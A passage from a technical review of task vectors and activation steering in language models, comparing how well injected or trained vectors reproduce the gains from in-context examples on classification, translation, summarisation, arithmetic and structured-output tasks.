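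The likely reason is that a constant vector added after the last layer shifts the score of "Sports" by roughly the same amount for every news story, so it cannot help the model distinguish sports stories from business stories. Hendel's fixed vectors, which are inserted at a lower layer, scored 70.8 per cent on the same datasets.

### Matching the model's predictions

Kwon and colleagues also propose a measure of how closely a vector imitates the examples. They call it d_NTP, for next-token probability:

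d_NTP = average over questions of D_KL(P_icl ‖ P_tv)

Here P_icl is the model's distribution over the possible labels given the examples, P_tv is its distribution given the vector, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the examples give two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the vector gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The model picks the same label either way, so accuracy would not reflect the difference.

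Accuracy was higher where d_NTP was lower, and the Linear Task Vector had the lowest d_NTP of five methods on all eight datasets. In the comparison with a constant vector, d_NTP was 0.147 for the matrix and 0.694 for the constant. The researchers fitted W to the states because there is no ready formula for minimising d_NTP directly. They prove that d_NTP is at most a constant times the square root of the average squared error in the states, so a good fit guarantees similar predictions.

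When the answer is a single-token label, d_NTP measures the only prediction that matters. For a longer answer, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts that the model writes when given examples. A divergence of 0.1 per token adds up to 3 over a 30-token sentence. The steered model also has to continue from its own text, which may contain mistakes that never occur in the text written with examples.

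### From labels to numbers

The eight datasets ask for labels such as the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Accuracy (per cent) | Share of the ICL gain recovered (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.5 | 0 |
| Function vector | 66.8 | 17 |
| Hendel's task vector | 70.8 | 38 |
| Linear Task Vector | 75.5 | 62 |
| Examples in the prompt | 82.7 | 100 |

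The Linear Task Vector used 256 unlabelled questions, whereas the two older methods used 32 labelled ones to choose their settings. When the group gave every method the same 256 questions, Hendel's vector rose to 72.3 per cent but still trailed the Linear Task Vector. Across all five models tested, the Linear Task Vector recovered between 61 and 85 per cent of the gain, so Llama 3.1 8B is near the bottom of the range. A variant that predicts changes in the output scores let a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model use examples that only a 72-billion-parameter one had processed, which raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 73.6 to 80.0 per cent.

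The group then tested numerical answers, which take several tokens to write. The model saw 30 examples, each with six random inputs and an output, and had to predict the output for new inputs. In one task, the output was a weighted sum of the inputs, and the average squared error was 5.13 with the Linear Task Vector and 3.97 with examples. In the other, the output came from passing the inputs through a random neural network, and the errors were 3.45 and 3.33, respectively.

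Given how the group generated the data, always answering zero would give expected errors of 6 and 3. Compared with that baseline, the vector helped only modestly in the first task, and neither the vector nor the examples did better in the second. The test is therefore weak evidence about longer answers, even though these errors look close.

### Four ways to fit and inject

For long answers, Kwon and colleagues fitted W either to the state before the first output token or to the states before every output token. They then injected either once, before the first token, or at every step.

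The three tasks were translating news sentences from English to French (WMT14), summarising news articles in one sentence (XSum) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). For GSM8K, the prompt with examples contained eight worked solutions. BLEU scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human translation, and ROUGE-1 scores a summary by the single words it shares with a reference summary. The brackets in the table show the share of the ICL gain recovered.

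| Fitted to | Injected at | Translation (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Mathematics (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | – | 28.4 | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| first position | first position | 30.5 (29%) | 26.0 (24%) | 20.4 (−7%) |
| all positions | first position | 30.1 (24%) | 25.8 (22%) | 20.4 (−7%) |
| all positions | all positions | 29.9 (21%) | 25.9 (22%) | 28.6 (23%) |
| first position | all positions | 17.2 (−153%) | 21.0 (−14%) | 1.6 (−76%) |
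| Examples in the prompt | – | 35.7 (100%) | 36.1 (100%) | 49.7 (100%) |

Each score averages three runs with different examples, and most scores vary by about a point between runs. The first three combinations are therefore hard to tell apart on translation and summaries, but all three beat zero-shot.

The two middle combinations use the same matrix, so comparing them isolates the effect of the later injections. Injecting at every step instead of once added 8.1 percentage points in mathematics and almost nothing on the other two tasks.

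Fitting the matrix at the first position and injecting everywhere cut accuracy in mathematics to 1.6 per cent, so the model failed nearly all the problems it could solve unaided. This matrix captures only how examples change the start of an answer. In the middle of a sentence it receives states unlike any in the fit, and it may keep making words that belong at the beginning more likely. A similar mismatch may have weakened constant steering in Zhu and Zhu's comparison.

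### How far to trust the percentages

The drop from 62 per cent to less than 30 is large, but its exact size means little. The shares of 29, 24 and 23 per cent come from picking the best of four combinations for each task after seeing the results, which slightly inflates them. Using the same combination for all three tasks, with fitting and injection at all positions, gives 21 to 23 per cent.

Dividing by the ICL gain removes the units but doesn't make the scores equivalent. A translation with one wrong word keeps most of its BLEU score, while a worked solution with one arithmetic error usually counts as wrong.

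The size of the ICL gain can also depend on how experimenters clean up the output. In *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, Bawden and Yvon (2023) tested the open model BLOOM on the same English–French dataset. BLOOM often translated a sentence correctly and then kept writing, for instance adding translations into Spanish, German and Italian. Its BLEU score was 14.9 zero-shot and 27.8 with one example. After a program cut off the extra text, the scores were 32.2 and 36.3, so the gain from the example shrank from 12.9 points to 4.1. A vector that added 2 points would recover 16 per cent of the gain measured on the raw output and 49 per cent of the gain measured after the cut.

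The tasks also differ in more than length. On one of the label datasets, where the task is to classify sentences as subjective or objective, the Linear Task Vector recovered only 30 per cent of the gain, about the same as its best result on translation. On another, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into categories, it recovered 85 per cent. Some of the loss on long answers may therefore come from harder tasks rather than more tokens.

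### What one better token can do

When the method injects only once, after the final layer, it can affect the rest of a translation or summary only by changing the first token. The gains of 2.1 BLEU points and 3.1 ROUGE points must therefore come entirely from a better first token, so they are not evidence that a task vector persists. This is an inference from where the injection happens, and Kwon and colleagues do not state it.

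In translation, a single token can prevent an empty answer, which occurs when the model stops before writing anything. *In-Context Example Selection via Similarity Search Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2024) describes empty answers and answers in the wrong language as major problems in translation by language models. With Mixtral 8x7B, giving one example always produced a sentence in French, but not always in Swahili or Wolof.

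The first token can also determine the output language. Without examples, 189 of BLOOM's 3,003 English–French translations were not in French, and one example reduced this to 44. If each of the 189 rose from near zero to about 30 BLEU, the average would rise by roughly 2 points, close to the gain that Kwon and colleagues measured. This estimate is rough because BLEU is not a simple average over sentences and Llama may translate into the wrong language more or less often than BLOOM.

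A small change in token scores may be enough to correct the language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested Qwen3 8B on text chosen to make it slip into the wrong language. At the points where it was liable to slip, a token in the right language was among the three most probable 99 per cent of the time.

A model can start in the right language and still translate poorly. *FilBench* (2025) found that one example helped a 7-billion-parameter model begin translating into Tagalog, but the accuracy and fluency of its translations varied considerably. *Translation Heads* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that mostly different attention heads represent the target language and the meaning to be preserved, and that translation requires both. Steering about 1 per cent of the heads for each function produced translations about as good as those from explicit instructions. The low shares in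 Kwon's test may therefore be due more to injecting at the final layer than to a general limit on vectors for translation.

For summaries, the first token might determine whether the model starts with the news itself, with a preamble such as "This article is about", or with more of the article. A preamble lowers the ROUGE-1 score, which usually combines the share of the summary's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary. If the reference has 20 words, a 20-word summary that shares 8 of them scores 40, while a 60-word answer that shares 10 scores 25. An opening that leads to a shorter answer could therefore raise the score without any better choice of content. Kwon and colleagues publish no sample outputs, so it is unknown which of these changes occurred.

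The opening matters in chat-style answers too. In *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2 7B's next-token predictions with and without examples on 100 conversations. The predictions differed mainly early in the response, and the group concluded that examples become redundant once the model has written the opening. Their method removes the examples after ten tokens, while copying stored states into the tokens that separate the question from the answer.

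In translation, a single injection recovered at most 29 per cent of the gain from examples, although a good opening should recover most of it if that conclusion also held there. Perhaps one token is too few, or the injection often failed to produce the token that the examples would have produced. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could take the first token that the model writes with examples, add it to the end of the prompt without examples, and let the model continue. The score would measure how much of the gain that token can provide without any vector, and repeating the test with the first ten tokens would show how much more a longer opening provides.

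### Why arithmetic needs more than an opening

In mathematics, accuracy was 20.4 per cent with one injection and 22.3 per cent zero-shot, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. Injecting either of the two matrices once gave exactly the same accuracy. They probably produced the same first token on most problems. If the software always picks the most probable token, the rest of the solution to those problems would also be the same.

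Changing the first token can sometimes make a model solve a problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) asked PaLM 2 how much 16 glasses would cost if every second glass were discounted. By default, it gave the wrong answer, "$60.00". When they made it start with a less probable token, "We", it worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, $64. Their method generates an answer from each of the ten most probable first tokens and keeps the answer with the highest model confidence. This raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B on GSM8K from 9.9 to 25.1 per cent.

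But much of that improvement comes from choosing among finished answers. On 100 problems, PaLM 2 scored 44 per cent with its most probable opening and 72 per cent when Wang and Zhou chose among ten complete answers by confidence. Choosing the most probable of the ten gave only 37 per cent. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), which extends the method to free-form answers, reports further gains even when the prompt already contains worked examples. An injection before the first token has to favour one opening before any answer has been generated. In the problem about the glasses, answers that began with "Kylar" or "If" were full sentences, like the start of a worked solution, but they gave the wrong price without any working.

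Even a model that always reasons first may gain little accuracy from a new opening. In Liu and colleagues' study of opening words such as "Okay" and "First", switching to "Okay" made the smallest model's remaining reasoning about ten times longer but raised its accuracy only from 74.1 to 75.4 per cent.

Worked examples also influence what the model writes after the opening. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that models tend to copy words for time and action from the examples, while taking content such as numbers from the question. That fits the one success in Kwon's mathematics test, where the group fitted and injected the vector at every position. After the last layer, the injection cannot perform any arithmetic, but it can change which words the model favours at each step, for example by making it more likely to write another line of working instead of an answer.

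Some of the improvement may also come from format. Grading programs often take the last number in the response as the answer, so a model that solves the problem and then starts another one can be marked wrong. Injecting the vector at every step could help the model stop after the first answer. Grading the working as well as the final number would show whether the extra 6 percentage points over zero-shot came from better reasoning or from stopping at the right place.

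## Does training the vector, or using several, remove the limit?

A single vector can hold enough information for a long answer, so lack of space doesn't explain the failures on word chains, translations and worked solutions. In one study, training a vector on correct answers, instead of copying it from a prompt with examples, more than doubled accuracy on short answers. Researchers have rarely tried this on long answers. When the parts of an answer need different operations, using a separate vector for each part has worked far better than using one vector at the start.

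### One vector for one sentence

A year before the first task-vector papers, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for vectors that would make a model write one particular sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. For each sentence x they started with a random vector z and adjusted it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights alone, to maximise

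Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1), z)

They then had the model generate text from only a start marker and z. The target sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, and ranged from 5 to 128 words. BLEU here compares the output with the target sentence, and 100 means an exact match.

| Where they added the vector | Every step | First step only |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 34.0 | – |
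| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward network | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Every layer | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Just before the output scores | 6.7 | – |

One injection in the middle of the network was therefore enough for almost every sentence. The words already written might explain the results of Zhu and Zhu, but not this result, because an opening such as "The" fits millions of sentences and the model wrote the right one. The altered keys and values at the first position must have kept supplying information missing from the text so far.

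The bottom row is consistent with Kwon's finding that a constant vector after the last layer made classification worse. The poor result at the embedding is less conclusive because that run used 1/100 of the learning rate used at layers 6 and 7.

Longer sentences were harder to recover, most clearly when Subramani and colleagues restricted the vector to fewer dimensions. The average score fell from 100 with 768 dimensions to 93.9 with 576, 83.3 with 384 and 43.4 with 192. Even the smallest vectors could recover short sentences, but they struggled with long ones. The full vector takes up 1,536 bytes at ordinary precision, and 128 words of English take up about 900, so it is not surprising that a text of that length fits.

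The model's knowledge of English also raised the scores. They were lower when the group shuffled the words of the book sentences, and lower still for random tokens, especially with a single injection. The vector apparently has to supply only what the model wouldn't predict on its own.

### Why a stored sentence is not a task

Gradient descent fitted z to the whole answer, so a different sentence requires a different vector, and the model has no question to answer. A task vector can't encode one fixed answer, because it must produce "rise" for "fall" and "nobody" for "everybody". It has to hold an instruction that later layers can combine with an input the vector was never fitted to.

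Subramani and colleagues came closest to this in an experiment on restaurant reviews. They subtracted the average vector of 100 negative sentences from that of 100 positive ones, then added the difference to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". The difference is a little like a task vector because it works on sentences outside the 200. But the new sentence still needs its own optimised vector, so the vector also stores the input. At higher strengths the output was often repetitive, as in one review that kept repeating the word "bitter".

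The GPT-2 result still rules out the vector's size as the limit. An instruction to give an antonym and then a company takes up far less space than a 128-word sentence, and newer models have longer vectors. If the vector from the last colon restores only the antonym, either copying a state from a prompt fails to capture the rest of the instruction, or the model can't apply the rest from that position. Li's idea of a minimal task scope is a version of the first explanation. Training a vector on the task can help decide between the two.

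### Training on correct answers

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, skipped the worked examples and trained the vector θ directly. For question x with correct answer y, they minimised

−log p(y | x, θ)

over a few hundred training questions, with the model's weights fixed. If an answer has several tokens, the loss is the average over all of them, so the later tokens count as much as the first. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B on seven tasks: capitals, antonyms, capitalised first letters and four kinds of text classification. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The model scored just under 80 with eight examples in the prompt.

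| Where they injected | Hendel's task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token, layer 16 | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Fourth prompt token, layer 16 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| Last five prompt tokens, layer 16 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 86.4 |
| Last prompt token, every fourth layer | 19.2 | 6.1 | 82.4 |
| Last five prompt tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2 | 0.4 | 51.4 |

The first row is somewhat unfair to Hendel's method, which normally searches for the best layer. However, the trained vector also did better at every other layer that Yang and colleagues tried. Since a better vector of the same size exists, much of the shortfall of extracted vectors on these tasks comes from the extraction.

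The second row is the most relevant to longer answers. In a film review of 20 or 30 tokens, the fourth token is far from the answer, so a vector there can affect the answer only if later positions attend to the altered state. Extracted vectors failed almost completely at that position, but trained ones lost only 5 points. Training can therefore produce vectors that still work across intervening text, at least when that text is a question.

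Using more vectors did not always help. Accuracy fell to 51.4 per cent in the last row, where a separate vector acts at every combination of layer and position. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the three simple word tasks.

These trained vectors evidently owe part of their success to narrowing the answer down to a few labels, and a summary or a translation has no such short list. A vector trained to label pairs of sentences as true, maybe or false scored 46.2 per cent on another task with the labels true and false, but at most 1.3 per cent on the other five tasks. For the sentiment task, a vector trained for a late layer favoured tokens such as "positive" and "negative".

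One vector can still combine two operations on the same word, which makes the task more complex without adding words. Yang and colleagues trained one vector to translate English words into French and another to turn masculine nouns into feminine ones, then added the two. With the sum, the model could turn "actor" into "actrice", and it did so more often than with examples in the prompt.

Their only test of longer output uses questions that offer a choice between something now and something better later, and the model has to choose the first. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 10, giving 10 for the immediate option and 0 for the later one or an irrelevant reply. The trained vector got higher average ratings than worked examples and both older kinds of vector. But an answer as short as "Watch a movie now" can get a 10, and its words are already in the question, so once the model has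 started on the right option, it only has to copy the rest. Ding's study is better evidence that training helps with length, because two trained vectors beat worked examples on image captions that are whole sentences.

A more direct test would train a vector on Li's chains, with the loss covering both words, and inject it once at the colon. If the company name then appeared, the extraction would be to blame for the original failure. If it still didn't appear after thorough training, a single injection at that position would probably not be enough for the task. This test would require no changes to Yang's method.

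### Training for the prompt alone

A vector also has to suit its injection schedule. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. Each injection changes the state h to h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. They trained v and α together, using 72 sample answers for each concept. One version acts on every token of the prompt and the answer, while the other acts only on the first two and last two tokens of the prompt.

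A language model rated each answer for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings and ranges from 0 to 2. The group then repeated the test on school mathematics problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

| Measure | Model | Written instruction | Vector at every token | Vector at four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
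| Steering score, ordinary requests | Gemma 2 2B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 1.06 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Steering score, long mathematics prompts | Gemma 2 2B | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 1.47 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| Mathematics accuracy (per cent) | Gemma 2 2B | 61.0 | 5.6 | 50.3 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4 | 6.9 | 79.2 |

Without steering, the two models solved 79 and 97 per cent of the problems. Steering every token destroyed nearly all of this ability, and steering four prompt tokens preserved most of it. On ordinary requests the four-token version also had slightly better steering scores, which agrees with Zhu and Zhu's results for simple averaged directions. (In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, a written instruction beat both vectors.)

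Bao and colleagues report that the best direction for steering the prompt differs from the best one for steering every token, and that a vector made for one schedule can't simply be reused for the other. Most earlier comparisons of schedules did reuse the same vector, which makes their results harder to interpret.

In the smaller models, however, altering four tokens had much less effect in a 1,000-token prompt than in an ordinary request of about 20 tokens. Only the 32-billion-parameter model steered better with the four-token version than with the full one. This comparison varied the length of the prompt, not the answer. The steering score covers each answer as a whole, so it can't show whether the concept lasted through the answer, and mentioning a bridge is a much looser requirement than carrying out a task.

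### A conversation from 36 vectors

The longest outputs in any of these experiments come from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*. A base model has learned only to continue text, so without further training it does not reliably behave like an assistant. The experiment kept the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base fixed and trained either one or three vectors for each of its 36 layers, using between 100 and 20,000 sample conversations. This meant training 92,000 to 276,000 parameters, compared with the model's 4 billion.

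With the best vectors, the model answered questions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and usually kept this up for six to eight exchanges before it began to invent the user's next message. Its main weakness was trouble ending its own turns. It did this more reliably than the plain base model but less reliably than the official chat version, and repetitive requests, such as one sum after another, made the problem worse. At three times the vector's trained strength, the model tended to write in Spanish, and beyond about four times it stopped immediately.

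The evidence is thin. Two of the 11 training runs produced gibberish, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the rest on only 25 tasks. The author found one run better in use than another that scored higher, and so advises caution about the grades. The vectors also seem to act on every token, and each finished exchange gives the model another example of how an assistant replies. So the experiment shows that trained vectors can sustain a style of writing for thousands of characters while the steering continues. An assistant's style is the same in every reply, so it is more like formality than a chain of different operations.

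### Which tasks fail with one vector?

Most studies of task vectors use a few dozen tasks at most. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with sample answers. They had larger language models write at least 30 question-and-answer pairs for each task. They applied Hendel's method to Llama 3 8B, with seven examples in each prompt. Another model scored each answer out of 10 for being the right kind of answer and, separately, for being correct.

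In a trial on 1,000 of the tasks, layer 15 of 32 worked best, but its average correctness score was still below 3. Format scores were consistently higher. For instance, a model might answer with a category, as the task required, but give the wrong one.

The successes include some whole sentences. With one vector, the model translated a 12-word sentence about a dystopian novel into good French, except that it called the novel a "livre" (book). It also turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." But the model failed to categorise a banana, a pen and a shark with the vector. It listed the three words in several different orders, whereas with examples it wrote "Banana: Fruit" and so on. When asked to label the parts of speech in "We love to travel in the summer", the model with the vector repeated the sentence.

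The French sentence is longer than the list of three categories, so length can't explain which of these answers failed. In the failed tasks, the model has to alternate between copying an item and labelling it. First-token scoring would have missed both failures, because "Banana" and "We" are the correct first words. But these examples are hand-picked, and the study does not compare scores across answers of different lengths.

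### A vector for each part of the answer

To find out why one vector fails, Tikhonov and colleagues gave the same language model descriptions of cars and examples of how to turn them into JSON, a structured data format. Each answer listed the car's colour, city and model, in that order. They compared three conditions on 100 descriptions: no injection, one vector at the arrow, and a vector at each step, taken from the matching token in the last example's answer. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token.

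| Next token | No injection | One vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector from the arrow had practically no effect on any of the six tokens, including the first, so there was no early effect that later faded. The later values were fairly likely even without an injection, because the answer already contained attributes that showed the pattern.

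The matching vectors for "color", "city" and "model" may have done little more than pass on a word, since those words are the same in every example. The vectors for the values are better evidence that a vector can convey an instruction. One taken just before "green" in the example made the model write "red" when the new car was red, so it conveyed something like "give the colour" rather than the colour itself. Li's comma vectors similarly restored only the next answer.

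It is less clear how far this would go towards a complete answer. Multiplying the six averages gives about 0.12, a rough estimate of how often a model that samples its tokens would get all six right. The method also requires knowing which vector belongs at which token, and a paragraph of prose lacks the fixed punctuation positions that JSON has. Because the method stores a state for almost every token of an example, it also saves much less over keeping the example in the prompt.

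### One distilled example

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why a single vector might fail on some tasks, however long the answer is. They propose that a task vector acts like one worked example, made by mixing the original ones. In the 2026 conference version, they call it a "representative demonstration".

The argument starts from a simplified transformer that learns from examples (x_i, y_i) by building a matrix W = Σ y_i x_iᵀ, up to scaling, and predicting Wx for a new input x. If the vector amounts to one mixed example (x̄, ȳ), then

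W = ȳ x̄ᵀ, so Wx = (x̄ᵀx) ȳ

and every prediction is a multiple of ȳ. Now consider a task that swaps x and y, such as changing small letters to capitals and capitals to small letters. It requires Wx = y and Wy = x. Both x and y must then be multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice gives c²x = x, so c is 1 or −1. One example can therefore teach this model to copy or to negate, but not to swap anything else.

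The group tested the prediction on Llama 7B, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Pair | Forwards, vector | Backwards, vector | Both ways, vector | Both ways, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and capital letters | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95 | 97 | 41 | 80 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |
| English and French | 84 | 70 | 35 | 54 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 73 | 83 |
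| Copying a letter | – | – | 98 | 100 |

The vector worked in each direction separately but mostly failed when the model had to choose the direction from the input. The exceptions were copying and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues identify with c = 1 and c = −1. Since the answers are single letters and words, the failures clearly show that a task can be too complex for an extracted vector even when its answers are short.

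But the theory fits real models only loosely. Taken literally, a model whose predictions are all multiples of ȳ couldn't capitalise the alphabet, because that requires 26 different outputs. A real model must already store the letter pairs, and the vector only selects them. "Happy" and "sad" are also not exact negatives of each other inside a model. The comparison with one example is imperfect too, because in Llama 13B a task vector without examples beat one real example in four of five groups of tasks and nearly matched it in the fifth.

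If one vector does the work of one example, several should help more. Dong and colleagues tested this by keeping real examples in the prompt and overwriting the state at every arrow, each with a vector from a different prompt. With four examples, average accuracy was 81.5 per cent without vectors, 84.7 with one at the last arrow and 85.6 with one at every arrow. The extra vectors helped most on the swapping tasks, where a single vector is weakest according to the theory, but they raised accuracy there by only about 2 points. It was 67.2 per cent without vectors, 70.4 with one and 72.5 with one at every arrow. All the vectors went into the prompt and the answers were short, so the experiment doesn't show whether several vectors would keep a long answer on task.
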